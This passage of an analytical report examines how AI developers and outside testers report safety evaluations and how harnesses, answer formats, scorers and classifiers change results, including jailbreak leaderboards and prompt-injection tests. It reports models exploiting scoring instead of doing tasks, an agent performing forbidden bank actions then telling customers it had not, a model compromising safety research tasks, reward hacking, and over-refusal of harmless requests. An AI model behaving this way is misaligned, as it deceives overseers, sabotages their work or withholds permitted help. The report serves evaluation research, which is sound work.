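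The researchers judged whether each report satisfied each checklist item fully, partially or not at all. Between them, the reports satisfied 16 of the 23 items at least partially, and 8 of those fully. No single benchmark met nearly as many. The best-documented benchmark in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable items at least partially, the best in the Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19. Developers could therefore make much of the needed improvement by copying one another. Google DeepMind, for example, gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals.

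None of the reports met the remaining seven items. They lacked example questions, clear conditions under which the developer would abandon its conclusion, and full details of elicitation, which is the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance. The checklist asks developers to describe their elicitation techniques in sufficient detail and to state the exact version tested and the safety protections active at the time. Of these gaps, the missing elicitation details matter most for comparisons. If one model scores 40% after a single plain question and another scores 50% after its testers have tried many prompts and kept the best answers, the first could easily be the more capable model, and nobody could tell from the scores.

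Reed and colleagues report a case in which the answer format alone changed the conclusion. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models look for problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later tested both models on a harder version that required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had reported the format it used, but a reader of its card would have concluded that o3 was no better than its predecessor at this task. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.

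Human scores are just as easy to misread. When the researchers added expert results to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did. The researchers note this mismatch, which limits what their virology comparison can show.

Longer reports did not solve the problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts 36 of the Claude 4 card's 122 pages as covering the most serious risks. Yet none of the card's biology and chemistry benchmarks met even half of the applicable checklist items. Developers wrote all three reports before the checklist existed, and McCaslin led the team that proposed it. The study also excludes trials with human participants and probing by experts, which were a large part of some developers'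 evidence. Its scores measure how well developers reported one kind of test, which may differ from the quality of their testing as a whole.

### How much of the testing was benchmarks

That exclusion affects the developers unequally. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg (2025) calculated what share of each company's biological tests were benchmarks, meaning sets of questions that software can grade. The share was about 40% for Anthropic, 50% for OpenAI and 80% for Google DeepMind. They counted ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. If the percentages refer to the same tests, adding one benchmark would have raised OpenAI's share from 50% to 60%, so small differences between the shares mean little.

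When a card relies heavily on benchmarks, outsiders can compare its results across companies and over time, and can often look at sample questions. But by mid-2025 models had reached or passed expert level on most public benchmarks. High scores on these tests don't settle whether a model could help an amateur through the practical difficulties of making a weapon, though low scores are reassuring. Ho and Berg thought the virology test more informative than the others because it targets practical knowledge that is hard to find in print. Virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on its questions in their own specialities.

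Other tests may be closer to the real danger but harder for outsiders to interpret. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25%, and one threshold was set at five times their score, which would have been 125%. The card didn't specify whether scores could exceed 100%. People outside the companies also didn't know how o4-mini would do in the same trial. Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to add stronger protections, because the tests could not rule the danger out.

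Their count describes June 2025, when they rated Meta's biological testing for Llama 4 as less comprehensive than Anthropic's or OpenAI's and knew of no published biological tests from xAI. By September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) included tests of dangerous capabilities, which the company had run on a "near-final release checkpoint". Like the o1 card, this leaves open what changed before release. The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

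### The case for each developer's own tests

Developers have good reasons to run tests that nobody else uses. A general benchmark can't measure how well Claude Cowork's combination of probes and blocking protects its users, and Anthropic needs to know that before it releases a model. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations in its own products, including cases that its earlier models handled badly, which makes the tests useful for finding and fixing weaknesses. But OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with those in the latest cards.

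Old tests also stop being useful. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older injection tests for this reason. Anthropic notes that a fixed list of known attacks can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may resist every attack on the list and fail against a new one.

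These arguments justify adding new tests, but developers can add them without giving up comparison. A developer can report the old and new tests together for one release, as Anthropic did with the two Shade attackers. Reporting both showed that a good score against the earlier attacker did not predict a good score against the stronger one, which readers could not have learned if Anthropic had reported only the new results. Developers can also run a shared outside test alongside their own. Gray Swan's benchmark is already such a test for injection, and Gray Swan (2026) has since launched a public tracker that covers injection among a wider set of risks.

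### Two readings of whole cards

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) had the same difficulties with a much larger collection in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*. For the newsletter Free Systems, they gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, or about 33 hours of reading at 240 words a minute. They wanted to reduce the most useful findings on each model to something the size of a Pokémon card.

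Campsie and colleagues found that some cards mostly report capability scores, while others give more space to safety or to release decisions. Even when two companies used the same benchmark, they often differed in reasoning effort, task selection or surrounding software. Campsie and colleagues don't blame developers for inventing tests, since many replace ones that no longer measure what matters. But scores on the harder replacements can't be compared directly with earlier models' scores. They also describe the August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 as the first extensive one for any Grok model. xAI had published earlier cards, so the claim depends on what counts as extensive.

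In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at the research institute Simula compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. CAISS found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest capability results, because they depended on Anthropic's internal software, large computing budgets or settings that the public API didn't offer. It found similar limits in the OpenAI and Google cards, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more about competitors' results and about test questions that had leaked into training data.

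Its sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". CAISS gives three examples from the June card. Testing by the UK's AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to compromise safety research tasks. Resistance to prompt injection and the handling of self-harm risks had also weakened. The sevenfold increase is hard to weigh without the underlying rates, because it could mean a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Simula adds that comparable declines appear in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and treats the pattern as an industry-wide problem.

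The September card's figures for Fable 5 are a poor check on the injection example. Fable 5 did worse than Sonnet 5 in both coding tests and the browser test, but these runs included fallback for the first time, and Opus 4.8 answered most of Fable 5's requests in at least one of them. The results therefore don't show whether Fable 5 itself is easier to attack than its predecessors.

The September card shows that Anthropic partly kept the habit CAISS criticised when reporting on injection. The executive summary accurately calls Fable 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model to date on the Gray Swan benchmark, but doesn't mention that the earlier coding attacker succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5, and about 30 times as often as against Sonnet 5. The summary does disclose weaknesses on other subjects. It reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single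 harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and was less honest under pressure.

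## Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the test setup

Comparing developers' cards can't isolate the effect of the setup, because the models and tests differ too. An experiment can isolate it by asking the same model the same questions in several ways. Gringras (2026) did this with six models in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which first appeared in March and was revised in October.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in the versions available in February 2026. Each received 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions about short passages, which often don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is the one that says so. TruthfulQA tests whether models avoid common misconceptions. A set of opinion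 questions tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's stated view. The last set, from XSTest and OR-Bench, mixes harmful and acceptable requests to test whether the model refuses only the harmful ones.

In the direct setup, the model received the question through its API and answered once. In ReAct, it could reason, call a tool and read the result for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of runs. In the multi-agent setup, a second copy of the model reviewed the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy could then revise it once. In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, separate calls, known as workers, each answered one part, and a final call combined their answers.

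Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had answered 2,000 sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. Software read the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, which made up 81% of the total. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the rest after Gringras had removed signs of which model and setup produced them. The main analysis was a logistic regression that accounted for differences between models and benchmarks and for repeated questions. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, but later added Mistral's model and the sycophancy questions and changed the type of regression.

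### The effect of each setup

| Setup | Safe responses | Change from direct API, in points (95% interval) | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct API | 75.9% | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

Gringras decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 points as unimportant in practice. The ReAct and multi-agent effects are statistically significant but smaller than this, while the map-reduce effect is much larger.

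The last column gives the number needed to harm. In medicine, this is how many patients would have to be treated for one more to be harmed than without the treatment. Here it is how many questions would have to go through a setup to produce one more unsafe response than the direct API. It equals 1 divided by the difference in rates. For map-reduce, it is 1 / 0.073 = 13.7, or about 14 questions, with a confidence interval of 12 to 16. On TruthfulQA alone, the share of truthful answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%, so the number is 1 / 0.193, or about 5.

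"Harm" is a strong word for these results, since on TruthfulQA it means choosing a false answer from a list. The pooled figure of 14 also depends on the mix of benchmarks. TruthfulQA supplied about a third of the responses, so its 19.3-point drop accounts for roughly 6 points of the pooled 7.3-point drop. On the refusal benchmark, map-reduce improved the score by 8.4 points, but the effects were mixed. GPT-5.2 refused fewer acceptable requests (37.1%, down from 57.1%), while Llama 4 refused fewer harmful ones (83.2%, down from 94.4%).

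The small average change in the multi-agent setup also combines opposite changes. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer, but rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those whose passage didn't. The critic apparently made models answer too often that they couldn't tell. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls fixed and changed only the reviewing instructions. Strict instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy in all six models, from a drop of 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 to 22 points for Mistral Large 2, while minimal instructions changed it by less than 4 points. So two products with the same "multi-agent" design could get quite different results if their critics' prompts differ.

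### How much of the drop came from the question's format

Map-reduce changed the question as well as how the model processed it. Gringras logged the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs and found lettered answer options in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 prompts sent to workers. The workers gave free-text answers, and the final call, which received the whole question, had to convert these into a letter.

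To test whether the missing answer options mattered, Gringras reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models with the options added to every worker's prompt. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers through the direct API, 157 with map-reduce, and 186 with map-reduce and the options restored. Across all five models, the totals out of 1,000 were 854, 681 and 784. Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the overall loss, but the share ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to nothing for Llama 4.

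This suggests that more than half of the drop on these two benchmarks came from the altered question. The estimate is rough because the new prompts also told workers to consider the options, which may have helped by itself. A smaller test, on 50 BBQ questions, supports the same explanation. It used a version of map-reduce from LangChain, a widely used agent framework, in which workers also see the original question. This version lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points, compared with 28 points for Gringras's version. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since asking models to reason step by step without splitting the question changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points.

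A company using such a harness would still get worse answers, so the drop matters for its customers. But the drop is poor evidence that the models' values or training failed, and the remedy is to pass the full question to the workers.

Format affects scores even when no harness splits the question. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the safe share from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ, from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it lowered the score from 85.4% to 76.2%. A judge model scored the open answers and software scored the lettered ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. Since removing the options raised the TruthfulQA score here, their loss can't fully explain the map-reduce drop. A more likely explanation is that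 the workers answered freely while the final call had to pick a letter, but Gringras did not test the effect of that mismatch separately.

### Whether the rankings changed

Among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, switching from the direct API to map-reduce changed some rankings. Opus 4.6 came first in both setups, but Llama 4 rose from last to second, mainly because the others' scores fell. Llama 4's own score barely moved, from 67.0% to 67.9%, while DeepSeek's dropped from 70.2% to 55.1%.

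The changes on sycophancy were larger. With map-reduce, the share of Opus 4.6's answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, taking it from first place to third. Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, but the average over the five models changed by only 0.4 points. Changing only the format could also reverse the order of the top two models. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% to Opus 4.6's 42.1% with answer options, but 60.0% to Opus 4.6's 75.0% without them.

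Gringras calculated that the setup explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Benchmarks were bound to explain a lot because they differ in difficulty. The setup's share can understate its effect on a particular model, because effects that go in opposite directions for different models mostly cancel out. A customer who uses one model in one setup gets the effect of that combination, whatever the average is.

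The study has weaknesses. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and calls for an independent team to repeat the work with a different model. Leaving Opus 4.6 out reduces the map-reduce effect to 5.6 points. The harnesses were simple, and the benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals to single requests, so they don't show what happens when an agent can act on a harmful request.

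### Agents that can act

Two later studies tested agents with more realistic tools. For the first, *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) built a simulated bank with rules on matters such as refunds and loan withdrawals. Four openly downloadable models handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses. The average share of cases handled correctly ranged only from 87.3% to 92.1% across harnesses, but one model, Qwen 3.8 Flash Next, ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%. It ranked first of the four models when a second call to the same model reviewed each action, and last when it had to search for the rules instead of having them in its prompt. Another model's results varied by only 1.9 percentage points.

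Huyut's results resemble Gringras's, with small average effects and larger ones for particular models, but the evidence is weaker. Huyut's test of whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the confidence intervals of neighbouring models overlap. The reviewer's benefit is clearer, because it cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% of cases without increasing wrongful refusals. However, Huyut also cites a test of coding agents in which three frameworks produced nearly identical rates of harmful violations.

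Harmful requests produced the largest changes. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They tried each request three times without a harness and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful. GPT-5.2 alone gave a harmful answer to one of the 50 requests (2%). The rate was 72% inside the DrugAgent harness and still 2% inside the STELLA harness.

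Lee and colleagues also used an automated attacker that rewrites a request in response to the model's replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone, and on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside each of the five harnesses. The harnesses had less effect on the newer GPT-6 Luna. None made it more likely to comply with plain requests, but the automated attacker's success rate rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%. One harness, CACTUS, instead lowered the attacker's success rate against GPT-5.2, from 56% to 36%.

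These rates are rough, since the researchers ran the automated attack only once and GPT-5.5 judged all the answers. No chemists checked whether the answers were correct, so the rates are better evidence of willingness to help than of danger. But a change from 2% to 60% is far too big to be chance, so a refusal rate measured on the bare model can be badly wrong for an agent built on it. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the changes. Each harness adds its own instructions, tools and repeated calls. Gringras's ReAct setup added little to the original question, which may be why it had a much smaller effect.

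### Budgets, harnesses and lower bounds

The setup of a capability test also includes how many tokens (small units of text) the model may read and write. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the UK's AISI raised this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in a cyber range test. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

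If a model's score is still rising when testers stop, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. It can support a finding that the model is dangerous, but not, by itself, a finding that the model is safe. Suppose a model completes 30% of the steps in an attack with 10 million tokens and 40% with 100 million. The model has already crossed a danger threshold of 35%, but the test can't rule out that it would cross a threshold of 45% with a larger budget. With a billion tokens, it might complete 50% of the steps or level off at 42%.

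A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but the limit may come from the harness rather than the model. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session so that the model kept the information it needed. Without this feature, the model could stop improving because it had lost track of its work, and testers could mistake that for the limit of its ability.

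The right budget depends on the attacker. If each attempt costs $200 and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $4,000 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. OpenAI also warns that testers can overstate the risk by allowing far more resources than the attacker would have.

Harness effects are also common in ordinary coding tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code. But a developer's own harness doesn't always help. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared harnesses on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher with its associated harness than with a general one, while GLM scored 6.8 points lower with its associated harness. The Claude, GPT and Qwen models showed no clear difference.

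The choice of model may still matter more than the choice of harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best and worst of five harnesses for one model were 4.9 points apart, while the best and worst of twelve models in one harness were 16.8 points apart. That comparison somewhat favours the models, since this gap tends to grow with the number of options tried. Most of the earlier studies the paper discusses also ran each pairing of model and harness only once or twice, so some of the differences they attribute to harnesses may be ordinary variation between runs.

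### Scoring the same runs differently

Testers can change a result by rescoring the same runs. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks about 13 hours long. Human reviewers then found that in some of the successful runs the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. When METR stopped counting those runs as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The lower figure better measures the work the model actually did, but it could understate the model's ability, because the model may have been able to complete some of those tasks properly.

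Gringras found that changing the scorer could reverse a conclusion. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords. When a judge model did the scoring instead, only one of five exploratory findings stayed about the same. In one of the others, a measure of DeepSeek's behaviour on borderline requests changed from a 14.2-point decline to a 3.6-point improvement. A separate bug inflated the gap between two agent frameworks. Software looking for an answer letter counted the pronoun "I" in long replies as an answer. After Gringras fixed this, the gap fell from 48 points to 15.

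An agent's measured violation rate also depends on whether the scorer reads what the agent wrote or checks what it did. Huyut scored the agent's actions in the bank simulation. In 26% of the 287 cases with a violation, the agent carried out the forbidden action and then told the customer that it hadn't. A scorer that read only the conversation would have recorded these cases, about 75 in all, as correct refusals, lowering the measured violation rate from 9.2% to 6.8%.

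### Where the setup makes little difference

Some changes to the setup have little effect on scores. Researchers writing in Epoch AI's newsletter tested OpenAI's openly downloadable model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. They varied the wording of the instructions and the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

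With only 198 questions, however, the test could have missed a modest effect. At a score of 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or 3.0 points, so a difference between two independent runs would have to be about 8 points to be statistically significant. Gringras's much larger sample could support the stronger claim that the ReAct and multi-agent averages were within 2 points of the direct API. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

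The setup has little room to affect GPQA-Diamond scores because the model sees the whole question and all the options, answers once and has no tools. The prompts differed only in how they asked for the answer. A system prompt with safety instructions is a much bigger change, as the claude.ai results showed. The setup also matters more when the model has to act over many steps. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

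The company that runs a model can distort the results of even a simple question-and-answer test. Epoch AI found that some providers of open models cut answers short or returned empty ones. When the researchers accessed gpt-oss through an intermediary, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning setting, so the low, medium and high settings performed the same, as if extra reasoning made no difference to the model.

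## Outside tests under common conditions, and what they still leave unequal

Independent testers can send every developer's model the same questions and score the answers in the same way. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues at Stanford did this in *HELM Safety* (2024) to fill gaps in what developers published. They tested 24 prominent models on five public benchmarks covering risks such as fraud, violence and discrimination. They also surveyed developers' published results for 23 models on those benchmarks, and found full results for only 17 of the 115 combinations of model and benchmark, with none for GPT-4o. Earlier outside tests had not filled these gaps. For example, the UK's AISI had published results for five models without naming them.

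HELM Safety has kept growing, and its leaderboard supplied results for 81 models on XSTest, one of its five benchmarks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*. All the models were run without a system prompt, so the test is a fair comparison only of models in that condition. On claude.ai, a system prompt reversed the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The lab also marks XSTest as saturated, so its scores no longer distinguish the leading models. Developers' own results don't fill the gap, because developers still rarely report responsible-AI benchmarks for frontier models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

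In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some of the external safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore reflected how the models had learned to behave and did not measure failure rates for ChatGPT or claude.ai. Each company also chose the tests for its competitor, so the exchange had no neutral examiner.

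### FAR.AI's attacks on four developers' safeguards

In July 2026, FAR.AI, whose researchers had argued for reporting results before and after mitigation, tested four competing products. Its team looked for "universal" jailbreaks, attacks that an offender could reuse for many different requests (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). They generated 1,000 attacks by combining known elements at random, and an experienced attacker on the team designed another 500. They tried all 1,500 on each product in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

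An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 harmful requests in one area (75%). To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, and any attack that worked on at least half of them went on to the full 72. This screening should have missed few universal jailbreaks, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% would pass the first stage about 97% of the time.

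| Product | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, so it depends on how many failed attacks FAR.AI paid for. If FAR.AI had run ten times as many attacks and all had failed, the bound would have been roughly ten times as high for the same products. The test therefore doesn't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. All the costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing products than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

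If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of such attacks are universal jailbreaks. But the elements can form more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks. The researchers also left out potentially more powerful attacks that adapt to a product's replies. By December 2025, AISI's specialists had found a way past every system they had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The two perfect results show that low-effort, fixed attacks of this kind rarely work, but not that a skilled attacker would fail.

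The scoring probably made all the counts too low. Compared with human judgements of 600 answers, the automated scorer missed 23.6% of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If it missed successes evenly, an attack that always worked would score about 76%, barely above the threshold. In biology it missed 33%, so the same attack would score only 67%, below the threshold. The misses can't have been quite that even, because the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Grok 4.5 had none, but that is weak evidence that its biology safeguards are sound.

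Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between products, and a gap of hundreds to zero is hard to explain by scoring errors. The settings don't explain the gap either. In the first stage, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning and the other two at high. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference favoured the two products that did badly. Gemini also had a much lower limit on answer length, but the researchers saw possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

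The counts measure how often each product complied. The researchers did not check whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone build a weapon, so one product could comply more often than another and still be less useful to a terrorist.

### Whether the leaderboard ranks models or products

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, counts refusal training, filters and monitors together as safeguards. The researchers reached each model through an API with the developer's defences in place. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, calls these the safeguards that developers "actually ship". The leaderboard therefore ranks products as sold through an API. Other versions of the same models, such as consumer apps, may have different protections.

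The whole product, including its classifiers, is the right thing to compare for someone worried about an attacker with an ordinary account. If a classifier stops an attack, the attacker has failed, whatever the model would have answered. FAR.AI also points out that attackers can move to whichever product is easiest to break, and comparing the products people can buy shows which one that is.

The count of universal jailbreaks isn't enough to determine whether Fable 5's zero came mostly from trained refusals or from classifiers, which matters to a Mythos 5 customer who has some of the classifiers switched off. Fallback to Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable 5's place, probably did not give attackers an easy route to harmful answers, since the researchers found no universal jailbreaks for that model either. But if Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests, a good result would be partly due to Opus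 4.8.

Excessive caution can also lower the count of universal jailbreaks. An API that rejected every message would have none, but it would be useless. FAR.AI's result for Fable 5 is impressive as a measure of security, but a buyer also needs to know how much legitimate work the same protections block.

### An index that penalises needless refusals

In *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tries to measure both kinds of error. Its Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The index uses five evaluations. Four are public: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own test of whether refusals hold up against common attack methods.

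The choice of weights is a value judgement, and it can decide which model ranks higher. In a made-up example using a simple weighted average, Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 93% and answers 98%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, A scores 92.7 and B scores 94.7. If they count four times as much, A scores 95.2 and B scores 94.0. A hospital that needs answers about drug overdoses and a company that runs a chatbot for children could reasonably want different weights.

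Scale AI's *Fortress*, the source of one of the components, reports the two errors separately. Each harmful prompt in the benchmark has a harmless counterpart. Scale AI ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce and lists their over-refusal scores alongside. Readers can then decide how much weight to give each error, which is harder with a single combined number.

Artificial Analysis also examines whether a refusal came from the model or from its API, which shows how far a product depends on its filters. But the index doesn't treat open and closed models alike. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, and runs openly downloadable models on its own machines without safety classifiers. It reasons that the test should reflect how a motivated attacker would use each model, and that someone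 who has downloaded the weights won't add a filter. This is a sensible way to study misuse, but a bank that runs an open model behind its own filter would get better protection than the index indicates, so for the bank the comparison favours closed products.

The choice of harms also limits the index. The first version covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, such as child abuse and mass-casualty weapons. It leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and names 24 other supporters, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and MITRE. These partners helped identify the harms of most concern. Some of them, including NVIDIA, release their own models, so they have an interest in what the index covers. They have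 little room to exploit that interest in the first version because its range of harms is so narrow, but later versions are due to cover more disputed subjects.

A good score on refusals is weak evidence of safety against other hazards. Gray Swan's public tracker has 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports very different rankings on two of them. On reward hacking, where a model exploits loopholes to score well without doing the task, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. On prompt injection, two other Google models did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3% and 2.5% of cases. The figures don't show a single model doing well on one test and badly on the other, but they do show that a developer's name is a poor guide to how safe its models are on a given test.

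The tracker's injection result also differs from the one in Anthropic's September card, although Gray Swan was the tester for both and each allowed 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 had a rate of 1.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark in the card, but Anthropic's models did worse than Google's 2.3% in the tracker. The models, scenarios or safeguards may have changed between the two, so the results can't be treated as interchangeable.

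### When a classifier passes on the test questions

Fable 5's safeguards interfered with outside testers' attempts to measure its abilities in June 2026. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how several testers handled this. When Opus 4.8 took over a request in Claude Code, the software recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. Testers using the API had to decide whether to add a fallback model or count each refusal as a failure.

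The choice between the two rules barely changed some scores but greatly changed others. Vals AI, a testing company, published results under both. The testers who run Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone.

| Test | Counting answers from Opus 4.8 | Counting refusals as failures | Only tasks that Fable 5 completed alone |
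|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, overall | 75.14% | 74.92% | – |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | 93.18% | 55.56% | – |
| Agents' Last Exam | 22.0% | – | 22.8% |

Without fallback, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond, the science quiz. The 37.6-point gap implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers behind the higher score. The lower score reflects what a customer would get from the API without fallback, but it is no better a measure of Fable 5's scientific knowledge, because the classifiers stopped it from answering questions it might well have got right.

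Artificial Analysis used only the combined approach for its Intelligence Index, a set of ten capability tests. Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks, and Fable 5 came first with a score of 64.9.

On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 declined about 35% of tasks or passed them to Opus 4.8. The testers separated the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself from mixed tasks, where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. On the tasks Fable 5 completed by itself, it passed 22.8%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8%. On the mixed tasks, the pass rate was 17.6%. Across both groups, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 24.0%.

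Separating the results keeps Opus 4.8's work from obscuring Fable 5's 7-point lead over it on the tasks Fable 5 did alone. But the classifiers had removed tasks that looked like biology or cybersecurity, so the 22.8% doesn't measure Fable 5's ability in the areas that matter most for safety. The mixed result doesn't measure Opus 4.8's ability alone, because Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through a task and continued from Fable 5's work.

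The combined score of 22.0% is also hard to interpret. If 35% of the tasks were mixed and every task counted equally, the two rates would average 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. An average of 22.0% would mean that only about 15% of tasks were mixed. The testers may have excluded some declined tasks or weighted them differently. To recalculate the result for a product with different classifiers, a reader would need the number of tasks in each group.

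### Tests with the classifiers off

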